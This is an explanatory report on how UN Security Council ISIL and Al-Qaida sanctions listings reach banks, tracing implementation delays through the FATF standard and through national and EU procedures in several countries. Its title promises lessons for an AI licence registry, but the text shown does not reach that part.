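# How UN Security Council sanctions lists reach banks, and what this shows for a treaty registry of AI licences

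## How a name passes from the Security Council to a bank

A United Nations sanctions list is a public register of people and organisations against whom every UN member state must take the same measures. The UN Security Council runs several sanctions regimes, and the UN publishes the names from all of them in a single file, the UN Consolidated List. These sanctions target the people and organisations named rather than a country's whole economy. The Council came to prefer them after the 1990s, when its general trade embargo on Iraq did great harm to ordinary Iraqis.

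One of these lists, the 1267 list, covers people and groups tied to Al-Qaida and to ISIL (Da'esh), also called Islamic State. It is named after Security Council resolution 1267 of 1999. Those listed face an arms embargo, a travel ban and an asset freeze, according to the *Counter-Terrorism Sanctions Fact Sheet* (2024) from Security Council Report, an independent research organisation in New York. Export-control offices handle the arms embargo, border guards handle the travel ban, and banks are mainly responsible for the asset freeze.

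An asset freeze bans anyone from moving a listed person's funds or making funds available to that person. The listed person still owns the money, which stays in the account under their name, and can use it again if the listing ends. The freeze also covers property that the person controls through a company or a relative. It applies even to people who hold nothing for the listed person, such as an employer who pays a wage or an insurer who pays a claim. The Council allows exemptions for basic expenses such as food and rent, and a separate rule protects humanitarian aid.

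A Security Council listing takes effect only through four steps, because the Council itself holds no customer accounts and supervises no banks. First, a committee of the Council adds the name to the list. Second, each state gives that decision force in its own law, which is called transposition. Third, a national regulator, which may be the central bank, an office of the finance ministry or a financial intelligence unit, sends the name to the firms it supervises and checks that they act on it. Fourth, the bank compares the name with its customers and payments, mostly using software, and blocks any matches. The time between the decision in New York and the block at the bank is the implementation lag. Much of a freeze's effectiveness depends on this lag, because a customer who hears of a listing can empty an account in minutes.

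### From the Taliban to a worldwide list

The sanctions regime began in October 1999, when the Council demanded that the Taliban, who then ruled most of Afghanistan, hand over Osama bin Laden. US prosecutors had charged him over the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa. Resolution 1267 froze Taliban funds and restricted flights by Taliban aircraft until the Taliban complied. They did not, and in 2000 the Council extended the sanctions list to Al-Qaida, according to The Soufan Center's *Assessing the Utility of the UN's Terrorism Sanctions Regime* (2024).

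Resolution 1390 of January 2002, adopted weeks after a US-led campaign had driven the Taliban from power, removed the list's link to Afghan territory. States now had to freeze the assets of listed people wherever in the world they lived. Most UN sanctions regimes concern a particular country and its conflict, but this one had become a list of associates of a group, with no obvious end.

In June 2011 the Council moved the Taliban to a list of their own, partly to help peace talks in Afghanistan, and kept the 1267 list for Al-Qaida. ISIL grew out of Al-Qaida's Iraqi branch and later broke with Al-Qaida. By 2015 it held large parts of Iraq and Syria. That December the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2253, sponsored jointly by the United States and Russia. The resolution added ISIL's name to the titles of both the committee and the list, as ReliefWeb reported, and made association with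 ISIL a separate ground for listing.

Resolution 2734 of June 2024 is now the legal basis for the sanctions. It also extended the mandates of the Monitoring Team and the Ombudsperson until June 2027, as foreseen in Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution on the ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions* (2024). The Monitoring Team is a group of experts who report to the committee on the threat and on how states apply the sanctions. The Ombudsperson examines requests from listed people to be removed from the list.

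In mid-December 2025 the list held 252 individuals and 89 entities. The committee removed the Al-Nusrah Front, a Syrian group, in February 2026 and added two Iraqis in March, according to Security Council Report's *Briefing on the Secretary-General’s Strategic-Level Report on ISIL/Da’esh* (2026). It removed three men in October. The latest change, on 20 November, amended the details of 81 existing entries, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Amends 81 Entries* (2026), a post on a compliance blog that reproduces UN notices. The total is therefore probably still close to 340.

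Some Council members think the list changes far too slowly. France pointed out in February 2026 that the committee had adopted only one new designation in three years. Denmark, which chaired the committee in 2025, warned that the list may lose its effect if it does not reflect the current leadership of terrorist groups. A bank that screens flawlessly against an outdated list can still serve the people who run ISIL's finances today.

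### How the committee decides

The committee consists of the same fifteen states as the Council and normally meets in private. Under the UN Security Council's *Guidelines of the Committee for the Conduct of Its Work* (2023), UN member states propose names by submitting a standard form with a statement of case. The statement describes the person's ties to ISIL or Al-Qaida and the kind of evidence for them, such as intelligence, court records, open sources or the person's own admissions. The proposing state may keep parts of the statement confidential and may ask the committee not to reveal that it made the proposal. Before proposing a name, it should, where possible, ask the person's country of residence or nationality for more information.

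The proposing state's evidence only has to show association with one of the two organisations, which includes financing, recruiting, supplying arms and other support. No criminal charge or conviction is needed, because the Council treats the sanctions as preventive.

The chair circulates the proposal in writing, and members have ten full working days to respond, or fewer if the chair accepts that the case is urgent. If nobody objects by the deadline, the name goes on the list. The committee decides by consensus, so a single objection stops the listing. This lets each of the Council's ten elected members block a name, a power that only the five permanent members have in the full Council. A member that fails to get agreement in the committee may take the matter to the Council itself, where it passes with nine votes unless a permanent member vetoes it.

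A member that is not ready to object can place a hold, which is a request for more time. It must give a reason and, after three months, report on its progress. Other members may add their own holds while the proposal is pending. The committee introduced time limits so that proposals would not stay pending for years. Unless a resolution sets a different period, a hold lasts at most six months, with up to three more in extraordinary circumstances. After that, the committee treats the proposal as approved unless a member has turned a hold into an objection. A hold also lapses when the state that placed it leaves the Council.

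China and Pakistan asked the committee to list the Balochistan Liberation Army, a separatist group in Pakistan, and its Majeed Brigade, but the request was put on hold. Media reports of June 2026, summarised by Security Council Report, attributed the hold to France, the United Kingdom and the United States, which reportedly found too little evidence of a link to ISIL or Al-Qaida. The group had claimed responsibility for a large attack in January, which the Council condemned, but the listing criteria require association with ISIL or Al-Qaida, and violence alone does not meet them.

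Such disputes add to a wider argument about whether the list is political. Pakistan has argued that UN counter-terrorism sanctions single out Muslims and should also cover far-right extremists. Panama wants designations to follow technical criteria rather than political ones. The committee's administration has suffered too. In early August 2026, Council members had still not agreed on who would chair their subsidiary bodies that year, and Denmark was due to chair a meeting of the 1267 committee only because it held the Council's rotating presidency.

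### What the UN publishes

Once the committee approves a name, the UN Secretariat updates the list the same day if it can, and by the end of the next working day at the latest. It sends every member state a note verbale (a formal diplomatic message) and issues a press release. It also e-mails updates, which private firms can subscribe to. The guidelines encourage states to pass the list on to banks, money-transfer businesses, border posts, airports, customs officers and charities.

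A bank sees none of the confidential evidence. It gets the entry and a short public summary of the reasons for the listing, and entries vary widely in how much they help identify a person. On 26 March 2026 the UN Security Council (2026) published an entry for an Iraqi with the alias Abu Omar al-Sarraf, and described him as a senior ISIL leader responsible for financial management. The entry gives his birth year, 1970, and his mother's name, but no passport or national identification number, and its only address is "Iraq". A bank that has a customer with a similar name and age has very little else to tell the two apart.

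In 2014 the committee listed Shafi al-Ajmi, a Kuwaiti, as a fundraiser for the Al-Nusrah Front. His entry included his full date and place of birth, his name in Arabic script, his national identification number and a Kuwaiti passport number in two forms that differ by one zero. The committee also grades aliases by quality. It marked "Shafi al-Ajmi" as good and "Shaykh Abu-Sultan" as low, a warning against matching on the second alone.

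Al-Ajmi came off the list on 24 October 2026 with two commanders of the same group, according to the notice reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *UNSC removes 3 from ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida sanctions* (2026). The state that had proposed the names asked for their removal. After such a request, the name comes off in 60 days unless all fifteen Council members agree to keep it, which reverses the usual consensus rule. The three men had stayed on the list for about eight months after the Al-Nusrah Front itself came off, because removing a group does not remove its members. The committee acted on a Saturday and issued its press release on the Monday, so a bank that relied on press releases would have kept the accounts frozen over the weekend even though the UN no longer listed the men.

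### Why a UN decision does not by itself bind a bank

A listing binds states because of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty. Chapter VII of the Charter lets the Council respond to threats to peace with measures that states must carry out, and Article 41 covers those short of armed force, including economic measures. Under Article 25, all UN members agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions. A state must therefore freeze the assets of a person on the 1267 list even if it voted against the resolution or has never sat on the Council. Under Article 103, Charter obligations prevail over a state's obligations under other treaties.

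Only part of what the Council writes binds states. They must freeze the assets of listed people without delay, but the UN Security Council's *S/RES/2253 (2015)* (2015) only urges them to nominate people for listing and to contribute information about those already listed. A state can therefore meet all its binding duties without ever proposing a name. Some of the practical steps that speed up a freeze are also optional. In a note verbale of March 2026, the UN Security Council (2026) encouraged states, but did not oblige them, to let their authorities act on e-mails, electronic copies or website postings. A state may still wait for paper copies to arrive through its foreign ministry.

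All these obligations fall on states. A bank is not a party to the Charter, and in most countries it has to obey a UN listing only because a national statute, regulation or order requires it to. If that law is missing or late, the state is in breach of the Charter, but the bank has broken no rule. If the bank withholds a customer's money without a legal basis, the customer could sue it for breach of contract. Canada avoids most of the delay because its regulations give changes to the 1267 list immediate effect (Mr. Sanctions, *Hot on the heels of the UN*, 2026), but the bank's duty still comes from those regulations.

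The regulator's part consists largely of forwarding notices. Guyana's Financial Intelligence Unit posted the UN press release of 26 March 2026 on its website. Jamaica's Betting, Gaming and Lotteries Commission posted the note verbale of the same date, since the duty to freeze assets covers casinos and betting shops as well as banks. At the end of the chain, the microfinance network VisionFund keeps on its website a copy of the notice in which the UN Security Council (2026) announced a further entry on 30 March. Posting a notice is easy to do and to verify, but a regulator will find it much harder to establish whether anyone at a small lender then searched the customer files, because that requires an inspection.

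### National terrorist lists under resolution 1373

Resolution 1373, which the Council adopted on 28 September 2001 after the attacks on New York and Washington, also requires states to freeze terrorist assets, but it creates no UN list. Every state must make the financing of terrorism a crime and freeze without delay the funds of people who commit or attempt terrorist acts, whatever group they belong to. Each state decides for itself whom to name, and it can ask other states to freeze the same person's assets, which they do if the evidence satisfies their own standards.

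So a bank usually has at least two terrorist lists to check, the UN's and its own country's, and the second can contain names that the first does not. For example, the United States put the Balochistan Liberation Army on its own terrorist list in 2019, years before it reportedly held up the group's UN listing. The two positions are consistent because an American listing needs no link to ISIL or Al-Qaida. As a result, a bank in New York cannot serve the group, while a bank in a country that has not listed it may be able to treat it as an ordinary customer.

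National lists also let states act quickly. A state that fears a suspect will move money can freeze the money under its own law during the committee's ten working days. The freeze applies only within that state's jurisdiction, so an account abroad stays open until the other country acts or the UN listing goes through.

### The FATF and "without delay"

Governments take their working definition of "without delay" from outside the UN, from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. FATF has about 40 members, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its 40 recommendations through a network of regional bodies. The recommendations are not a treaty and are not binding in international law.

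Recommendation 6 covers targeted financial sanctions against terrorists. It calls on countries to freeze without delay the funds and other assets of people listed under the UN's terrorism resolutions, and to make sure that nobody makes funds available to them. It applies both to names from the 1267 committee and to names a state has chosen itself under resolution 1373.

The FATF's glossary defines "without delay" separately for UN and national listings. For a UN listing it means, ideally, within a matter of hours of the committee's decision. For a national listing, the clock starts once the authorities have reasonable grounds to suspect that a person is a terrorist or finances terrorism. In both cases, the FATF says the purpose is to stop the money before it can leave. The word "ideally" gives countries some room, but a standard of hours still rules out many ordinary ways of making law. A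 government that has to draft an order for each new name, get a minister's signature and print the order in an official gazette will rarely finish within the day, and a parliament never will. States that meet the standard tend to have laws that automatically adopt the UN list and every future change to it.

The FATF and its regional bodies check this through mutual evaluations. A team of officials from other countries reads the laws, visits for two or three weeks, interviews regulators and banks, and writes a report that the members debate and publish. The report grades the country's rules against each recommendation, from compliant to non-compliant, and grades how well the system works in practice, from high to low effectiveness. A country with a good statute can do well on Recommendation 6 and still get a poor effectiveness grade because its banks learn of new names a week late, or because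 nobody can show that the banks have ever checked for them.

Saskia Rietbroek, a specialist in sanctions compliance, counts Recommendation 6 among the "big six" that the FATF regards as vital in every country, whatever its level of risk. The other five cover the crime of money laundering, the crime of terrorist financing, checks on customers, record-keeping and reports of suspicious transactions. A country rated non-compliant or only partially compliant on three or more of the six may face a closer review. Weak grades affect some countries more than others, because in October 2024 the FATF decided to concentrate these reviews on its own members, on richer countries and on larger financial systems, and to give the least developed countries more time.

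If the review goes badly, the country agrees an action plan with the FATF and goes on a public list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, commonly called the grey list. The FATF updates the list three times a year. Angola was on the October 2025 version (FATF, 2025). A year earlier, its government had made a political commitment to carry out a six-part plan, which included better supervision of businesses outside banking, access to information about who really owns companies, and more prosecutions for money laundering. The sixth part requires Angola to demonstrate an effective process for applying targeted financial sanctions without delay, so passing a new law would not be enough to complete the plan.

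The FATF cannot fine Angola or any other country. Grey-listing hurts a country through private decisions, mainly those of the foreign banks that its own banks use to make international payments. Some of these foreign banks ask more questions about each transfer from a listed country, some charge more, and some stop doing business with its banks, which finance ministers quickly notice.

No UN body can bring similar pressure. The 1267 committee can oversee how states apply the sanctions, study the Monitoring Team's reports and offer outreach, but it cannot publicly grade or penalise a state. Either step would require a new Council resolution against the state, which any permanent member could veto. In practice, the deadline for carrying out a decision that binds all 193 UN members comes from a body of about 40 members, and it puts the most pressure on countries whose banks depend on foreign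 ones.

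## A 2026 list update followed through several countries

On Friday 20 November 2026 the 1267 committee changed its list twice, and the UN Secretariat in New York announced the two changes three days apart. The first change concerned only Hani al-Sayyid al-Sebai Yusif, an Egyptian whose entry gives an address in London. The committee added that a photograph of him is available for an Interpol notice. The Secretariat e-mailed its subscribers about this at 5:20 pm the same day, according to the copy in Mr. Sanctions' *November 20, 2026* (2026). The second change affected 81 entries, including al-Sebai's, and the Secretariat e-mailed subscribers about it at 5:47 pm on Monday 23 November. In that e-mail, which Mr. Sanctions also reproduced, the Secretariat gave the Friday as the date of the list update.

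The three-day delay probably did no harm. The committee had finished its annual review for 2025 and wrote the same review date, 2 November 2026, into each of the 81 entries. Banks have no reason to check their customers against that date. But the same office sends the same kind of e-mail to announce a new name, and three days is long enough to empty an account. Late notice of a removal keeps people from their own money. The Secretariat also waited until the Monday to send its e-mail about the three men removed on Saturday 24 October, as Mr. Sanctions shows.

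### The four forms of a UN notice

The UN announces each change in four forms, which reach different readers. One is a numbered press release on the UN website. For an amendment, it reprints the whole entry with deletions struck through and additions underlined.

The note verbale goes to the ambassadors who represent states at the UN. The central bank of Mozambique keeps a copy of one that the UN Security Council (2026) sent on 30 March. It contains the same entry as the press release, below a reference number and a diplomatic greeting. The embassy in New York has to send the note to the foreign ministry at home, which then has to pass it to whichever authority deals with banks, and each of these offices has its own working hours.

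The e-mail to subscribers contains links to the other documents but no names. On 23 November one link wrongly led to the note verbale about al-Sebai, so an official who opened only that document would have found one amended entry instead of 81.

The fourth form is a file in XML, a text format that labels each piece of data so that a computer can tell a surname from a passport number. The file holds the entire Consolidated List, which had 684 individuals and 193 entities in March 2025, according to the UN Security Council's *United Nations Security Council Consolidated List*. Each person has a permanent reference number, such as QDi.439, in which "QD" stands for the ISIL and Al-Qaida regime and "i" for an individual. Four fields hold parts of the name, and others hold aliases, birth details, nationality, documents and address. A field reads "na" where the committee has no information.

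Screening software generally reads this file, not the other three forms. Oracle's *UN Watch List*, part of a manual for the company's screening product, directs users to the address of the XML file. For another list, Oracle's *Pre-configured Watch List Information* instructs users to enter the list's address in a download task, which then fetches the file. OpenSanctions, a company that gathers sanctions lists into one database, has checked the UN file every four hours. How soon a bank gets a new name therefore depends largely on the schedule set by its own staff or data supplier.

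This can put a bank's computers ahead of its compliance officers. If the Secretariat's date is right, software that fetched the file over the weekend of 21 November had the 81 amendments before anyone received the e-mail. The opposite happens when an officer reads an e-mail at once but the software will not load the file until night. The web page that people consult can fail too. On 26 March 2026, when the committee listed two Iraqis, the UN's English list page was under maintenance until the next day. The notice reproduced in the BVI Financial Services Commission's *United Nations Secretariat Updates* (2026) gave direct links to the files instead. (BVI stands for the British Virgin Islands.)

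### One new name, nine days

On Monday 30 March 2026 the committee added Hamidah Nabagala, a Ugandan with an address in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, to its list. According to the Reserve Bank of India's *Implementation of Section 51A of UAPA, 1967* (2026), which reprints her entry, the committee described her as a mediator in financing channels for ISIL in Central Africa and said she had been charged with financing a bombing in Kampala, Uganda's capital, in 2021. The entry has her full date of birth and the number of a passport valid until 2029. The entries for the two Iraqis listed four days earlier also have full dates of birth, but no passport numbers.

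The UN Security Council's press release, *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Adds One Entry* (2026), is dated 30 March, the day of the decision. The Secretariat updated the list the same day. The British government published its notice on 31 March, and India's central bank wrote to banks on 1 April. The Central Bank of The Bahamas' *Public Notice* (2026) and the TCI Financial Services Commission's *Financial Sanction Notice 24 of 2026* (2026) followed on 2 April. The TCI commission is the regulator of the Turks and Caicos Islands, a British territory. Its notice cites the update to the British list, so the name had gone from New York to London and then to the islands' attorney general before the regulator passed it on. The EU, which needs a new legal act for each name, added her on 8 April, nine days after the UN.

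These dates show when authorities told firms about her, but not when any bank froze any assets or whether she had an account in any of these places.

The name also changed on the way. The UN entry lists two alternative surnames and two spellings of her first name as four separate low-quality aliases. The British notice combines some of these into full names, while the log of the British Virgin Islands regulator drops the last letter of her surname. The UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Amends One Entry* (2026), dated 8 July, then corrected her surname to Nabaggala, previously one of the low-quality aliases. Even banks that loaded the entry on the first day therefore had the old spelling as her main name for a little over three months.

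### Canada and the United Kingdom: the UN list as national law

Canada and the United Kingdom each have one law that refers to the 1267 list as it stands from day to day, so neither needs a new law for each name. Regulation 5 of *The ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida (United Nations Sanctions) (EU Exit) Regulations 2019* (2019) applies the British asset freeze to each person "for the time being named" on the list. The freeze therefore starts when the committee adds a name and ends when the committee removes it, without any decision in London. The freeze on the three men removed on Saturday 24 October ended that day, whether or not their banks knew.

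Canada's rules date from 1999, the same year as resolution 1267, and work the same way. Mr. Sanctions had reposted the Canadian government's notice on al-Sebai's photograph by 8 pm Eastern time, less than three hours after the UN's e-mail. When the separate Taliban list changed on 27 August, Mr. Sanctions' *August 28, 2026* (2026) reproduced the Canadian notice the next day.

Britain usually issues its notice on the next working day after a UN change. Mr. Sanctions' *October 16, 2026* (2026) and Mr. Sanctions' *October 27, 2026* (2026) each reproduce a notice issued one day after the change. When the UN makes a change on a Friday, the British notice comes on Monday, as happened with an amendment of 4 September in Mr. Sanctions' *September 7, 2026* (2026) and with al-Sebai's photograph in Mr. Sanctions' *November 23, 2026* (2026). The notice for a ship that the UN added to its Libya list on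 Tuesday 24 November did not come until Thursday, according to Mr. Sanctions' *November 26, 2026* (2026).

The British list is an edited copy of the UN's. The notice of 23 November dealt only with al-Sebai's photograph, and his British entry still lacked the review that the UN had recorded in October 2023. Leaving out review dates does no harm, but a misleading designation date could. The UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Sanctions Notice* (2026) on Nabagala dates her designation to 31 March, but under regulation 5 she was already a designated person on 30 March. A bank relying on the notice's date might wrongly conclude that a payment to her that evening was lawful.

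In the same notice, the FCDO says the duty to freeze applies to anyone who knows, or has "reasonable cause to suspect", that they are dealing with a listed person's funds. This gives some protection to a bank that could not yet have known about the listing. The protection weakens as the hours pass, because the UN's file is public and free. A bank that had not checked it for a week would struggle to argue that it had no cause for suspicion.

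Automatic effect thus removes the legal part of the lag, but the bank still has to find out what the law now requires. It also means that no national authority reviews the evidence before the freeze begins. Courts later took up this objection on behalf of listed people.

### Mauritius: everyone has the same 24 hours

Mauritius has set a time limit for the FATF's "without delay". Its Sanctions Act of 2019 defines "immediately" as without delay and not later than 24 hours, and the Act uses that word for most of its duties. *Implementation of Targeted Sanctions*, which the Bank of Mauritius, the country's central bank, updated in August 2026, explains how the deadlines relate to each other.

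A government office called the National Sanctions Secretariat has 24 hours to issue a public notice of any change to a UN list. It also directs the financial intelligence unit to send the notice to regulators and firms. With or without this notice, the freeze applies no later than 24 hours after the UN publishes the change. Each bank must search its customers and transactions and report what it found within the same 24 hours.

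All these periods run at the same time. If the Secretariat took its full 24 hours, a bank that waited for the notice would have no time left to search, so in practice a bank has to watch the UN's list itself. The central bank also requires it to consult the list regularly.

The rule covers amendments and removals as well as new names, so it applied to the 81 amendments of 20 November even though they affected nobody's money. Counting from the UN's date for the update, the deadline for screening expired on Saturday 21 November, New York time. The Secretariat sent its e-mail about two days after that, so a Mauritian bank that relied on the e-mail would have missed the legal deadline.

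When Mauritius itself names people under resolution 1373, the 24 hours start with the public notice because there is no UN publication. The government must also ask a judge for a freezing order.

Mauritius can also check whether a bank searched its files at all. Banks must report to the central bank even when they find no match, so a missing report is a sign that a bank may have skipped the search. A bank could still file a report without searching, so the central bank also requires banks to keep evidence of every screening and reviews their systems. This takes both sides far more work than posting a notice on a website, because a change to a single entry requires searches and reports across the banking sector.

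### India: a letter for every change

In India, the foreign ministry informs the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, of changes to the list. The Reserve Bank then writes to the heads of commercial banks, co-operative banks, rural banks and other lenders. Its letter on Nabagala reprinted her full UN entry and cited the press release as the document the ministry had passed on.

The legal basis is section 51A of the Unlawful Activities (Prevention) Act of 1967, India's main anti-terrorism law. Under the central bank's rules, a bank must ensure that it has no account in the name of anyone on the UN's terrorism lists. This duty refers to the UN's lists, not to the letters. A summary of a 2025 letter on TaxGuru (2025), an Indian tax and finance site, notes that the central bank expects lenders to check the lists regularly. A large bank with screening software will often have the name before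 the letter arrives, while a small rural co-operative may well learn of it from the letter.

In India, a UN listing is enough to start a search for matching accounts, but the government must decide separately whether to freeze each account found. Under a government order of February 2021, a bank that finds a match must stop the customer's transactions and report to the Home Ministry, where an official checks the match and issues the formal freezing order.

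The time the letters take varies a good deal:

| UN change | Date of change | Letter to Indian banks | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abubakar Swalleh, a Ugandan-born man, added | 16 June 2025 | 19 June 2025 | 3 |
| Two Syrians removed, including President Ahmed al-Sharaa | 6 November 2025 | 14 November 2025 | 8 |
| Two Iraqis added | 26 March 2026 | 27 March 2026 | 1 |
| Nabagala added | 30 March 2026 | 1 April 2026 | 2 |
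| Seven entries removed | 21 May 2026 | 22 May 2026 | 1 |
| Nabagala's surname corrected | 8 July 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 1 |
| One entry on the Taliban list amended | 27 August 2026 | 7 September 2026 | 11 |

Most of these dates come from the Reserve Bank's own letters, including those on the Syrians, the Iraqis and the corrected surname. The date of Swalleh's listing comes from the UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Adds One Entry* (2025). The dates for the seven removals and the Taliban amendment come from two Indian sites that republish official letters, CAsansaar (*UAPA Section 51A Update*, 2026) and TaxGuru (*RBI Notification*, 2026).

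The median delay is two days. All three additions went out within three days, and the two slow letters concerned a removal and an amendment. Officials may give priority to new names, though seven cases are too few to be sure. The route can work overnight, but nothing in it guarantees that. The Taliban amendment took eleven days to reach Indian banks, although a Canadian notice of it appeared within a day.

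### Hong Kong: fourteen months for a resolution

Hong Kong has its own laws and courts but leaves foreign affairs to Beijing. Its chief executive makes regulations on UN sanctions when China's foreign ministry instructs the city to do so. This process was very slow for Security Council resolution 2368, which renewed the ISIL and Al-Qaida sanctions on 20 July 2017.

The instruction from Beijing came in November 2017, about four months later. Hong Kong took another ten months to carry it out. Its government approved a regulation on 18 September 2018, which came into force when it was published in the official gazette on 21 September, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *United Nations Sanctions (ISIL and Al-Qaida) Regulation* (2018). By then the UN list had 263 individuals and 82 entities.

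Some of those names had legal force in the meantime under a second Hong Kong law, the United Nations (Anti-Terrorism Measures) Ordinance. Under this law, the government publishes in the gazette the names of terrorists whom the Security Council has designated, and giving money to a person on that list was already a crime. But until an amendment took effect at the end of May 2018, moving the person's existing funds was banned only if the security secretary had ordered a freeze on that particular property. A bank in Hong Kong in early 2018 could therefore be barred from paying a gazetted person and yet have no general duty to block the account. If the government had not yet gazetted a name, the ban on payments did not apply either.

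The 2018 regulation applies the sanctions to everyone the UN committee has listed and lets the commerce secretary publish their names on a government website, so adding a name does not require a new regulation. The older gazetted list continues beside it. HKICPA's *Anti money laundering*, a page of the city's accountancy institute, includes a version of the gazetted list dated 22 May 2026, the day after the UN removed seven entries. The date suggests that gazetting is now much faster than it was for the resolution, though it does not prove that the new version reflects the removals.

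### The United States: a separate decision

Before an American bank has to freeze the account of someone on a UN list, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury office that issues and enforces sanctions lists, must make its own designation. For terrorism, it usually does so under an executive order that President George W. Bush signed in September 2001. The bank's duty begins when OFAC adds the name to the SDN List, its main list of people whose assets American firms must block. OFAC announces changes by e-mail, as the UN does, and American screening software reads OFAC's own data files.

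This route was by far the fastest for Nabagala, though in theory it is the slowest, since the decision could come years after the UN's or never. OFAC designated her in July 2024, about twenty months before the UN committee did, so American banks had nothing left to do when the UN acted. The United States maintains its own large terrorist list and often names people before the UN does. An American bank can mostly ignore the date of a UN listing when working out its legal duties, but a bank with branches in other countries has to follow both lists.

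### Where the time goes

The lag has four parts: the UN's notice, the legal effect in the country, the regulator's notice to firms and the bank's upload of the new file. Several can run at once, so the total lag can be shorter than their sum. In Canada and the UK, for example, a bank can load the UN's file before its regulator sends a notice.

The timing of the bank's upload is the least certain, because banks do not normally publish when they load a file. Software that checks for updates every four hours will usually pick up a new name the same day, while a bank that loads its lists once a night may take most of a day. The bank then has to search its existing customers again and have staff review possible matches. If those staff do not work at weekends, a match to a name added on Friday evening can wait until Monday for review, even if the software found it on Saturday.

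The table shows the time elapsed since the UN's decision. It uses Nabagala's listing where a dated national notice exists and other cases where one doesn't. The entries for Mauritius are legal time limits, and the upload times are estimates based on how the software works.

| Country and case | UN notice | Legal effect | Regulator's notice | Bank's upload | Longest part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
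| Canada, amendment of 20 November 2026 | Same day, 5:20 pm | Same day, automatic | Same evening | Hours to a day | Bank's upload |
| United Kingdom, Nabagala | Same day | Same day, automatic | Next day; three days after a Friday change | Hours to a day | Regulator's notice, though the duty does not wait for it |
| Mauritius, any UN change | Usually same day; three days for the e-mail on the 81 amendments | Within 24 hours of UN publication | Within 24 hours | Search and report within the same 24 hours | The UN's e-mail, if a bank relies on it |
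| India, Nabagala | Same day | Duty to search refers to the UN list; freezing order for each account found | Two days; one to eleven in other cases | Hours to a day, or after the letter at a bank without software | Regulator's notice |
| Hong Kong, resolution 2368 | July 2017 | September 2018, with partial cover for gazetted names | Same day as the regulation | Hours to a day | Legal effect, fourteen months |
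| United States, Nabagala | Same day, with no direct effect on banks | Twenty months before the UN, by OFAC's own decision | With OFAC's designation | Hours to a day after OFAC's notice | OFAC's decision, which here came first |

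## The European Union's extra legal step

The European Union added Hamidah Nabagala to its own list on 8 April 2026, nine days after the UN. During those nine days a bank in an EU country could read her name on the UN's website, but it had no duty to freeze her money unless its own country had a law covering such gaps.

The gap exists because EU countries apply UN asset freezes mainly through EU law. The EU keeps its own copy of the 1267 list in an annex to Regulation 881/2002, which the member governments adopted in May 2002. An EU regulation binds people and firms in all 27 member states directly, without national statutes. Regulation 881/2002 requires banks to freeze the assets of everyone named in the annex, so it does not cover a person the UN has listed but the EU has not yet added.

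### How the Commission adds a name

EU sanctions normally rest on two legal acts. The first is a foreign-policy decision under Article 29 of the Treaty on European Union. The second is a regulation under Article 215 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which turns the policy into duties for banks and other firms. Pavlidis (2025) describes this as a two-tier system in *Targeted Financial Sanctions and the Evolving European Union AML/CFT Framework*. For the 1267 list, both acts already exist, so adding a name requires only a change to the regulation's annex.

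The European Commission, the EU's executive, makes that change. It drafts an amending regulation, consults its own departments, translates the text into the EU's official languages, adopts it and publishes it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission adopted the 243rd such amendment on 3 March 2016, an average of about one every three weeks since May 2002, counting removals and corrections as well as new names. For some other UN lists, including the one on North Korea, the amendment has to come from the Council of the EU, where member states' ministers meet.

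MONEYVAL (2024), a review of how assessors have treated EU law in mutual evaluations, attributes most of the delay to the consultation and the translation. The Commission has tried to shorten the process with an expedited procedure, but the review found that a gap remains, without giving its length in days. In Nabagala's case the nine days included the long Easter weekend, which left the Commission at most five working days. Without the holiday the process might have been faster, but it would hardly have finished within the few hours that the FATF considers ideal.

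The Commission also runs a public database of everyone under EU financial sanctions. According to MONEYVAL, it includes people whom the UN has listed but the EU has not, with a note that the EU measure is pending. A bank that screens against this database can get an alert on a customer before EU law requires it to freeze the account.

### How assessors judged the delay

MONEYVAL is a committee of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. It carries out mutual evaluations against the FATF's standards in countries that the FATF does not evaluate itself. MONEYVAL covers thirteen EU members, including Poland, Hungary and Cyprus, and its 2024 review compared the reports on all thirteen.

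The reports agreed that the EU applies UN terrorism listings too slowly to meet Recommendation 6, which requires action without delay. Some added that the delay can amount to prior notice. Regulation 881/2002 lets the Commission add a person to the annex without telling them first, so that they cannot move their money before the freeze. But by then the UN has already named the person in a press release, so they may have known for a week that the freeze was coming.

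The EU draws up a second terrorist list itself to carry out resolution 1373. Some of the reports found no delay there, but the list is not quick to change. A member state or the EU's foreign-policy chief proposes a name based on a decision by a national authority, such as a court. A working party of all member governments then examines the proposal. The evaluation of Estonia found no clear time limit for the first steps, after which governments normally have 15 days to respond. The Council of the EU then decides, and the freeze starts at once in every member state.

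The second list may therefore take longer from proposal to freeze than the first takes from UN listing to freeze. The delay does less harm, because it comes before the name is public, whereas the EU's paperwork for a UN listing follows the public announcement.

The thirteen reports agreed less on other points, and the review found that they described the EU's mechanisms in a "diverse and inconsistent manner". In 2018, for example, assessors wrote that Latvia had no explicitly defined mechanism for identifying people to list under resolution 1373. In 2022 another team, assessing Estonia, described the EU's mechanism in full under the same heading, although both countries belong to the same EU system. A difference in grades between two EU countries may therefore reflect differences between assessors as well as differences in law.

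The EU's procedure alone could not meet the standard, so the assessors also looked at what each country did to fill the gap. MONEYVAL's review does not discuss most of these national laws, but it quotes two defences governments offered relating to a similar standard, Recommendation 7, which covers sanctions against the spread of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction.

In its 2018 evaluation, Lithuania did not dispute the delay, but argued that the EU had already sanctioned many people and companies that the UN had not listed, and that Lithuanian firms applied new UN names without waiting for the EU. Most of the firms the assessors met confirmed that they did so. These voluntary freezes keep the money from being moved, but they leave the bank exposed to liability. Regulation 881/2002 protects a bank from liability if it freezes funds in good faith on the basis that the freeze accords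 with the regulation. A bank would struggle to rely on that protection for a customer whom the regulation did not yet name.

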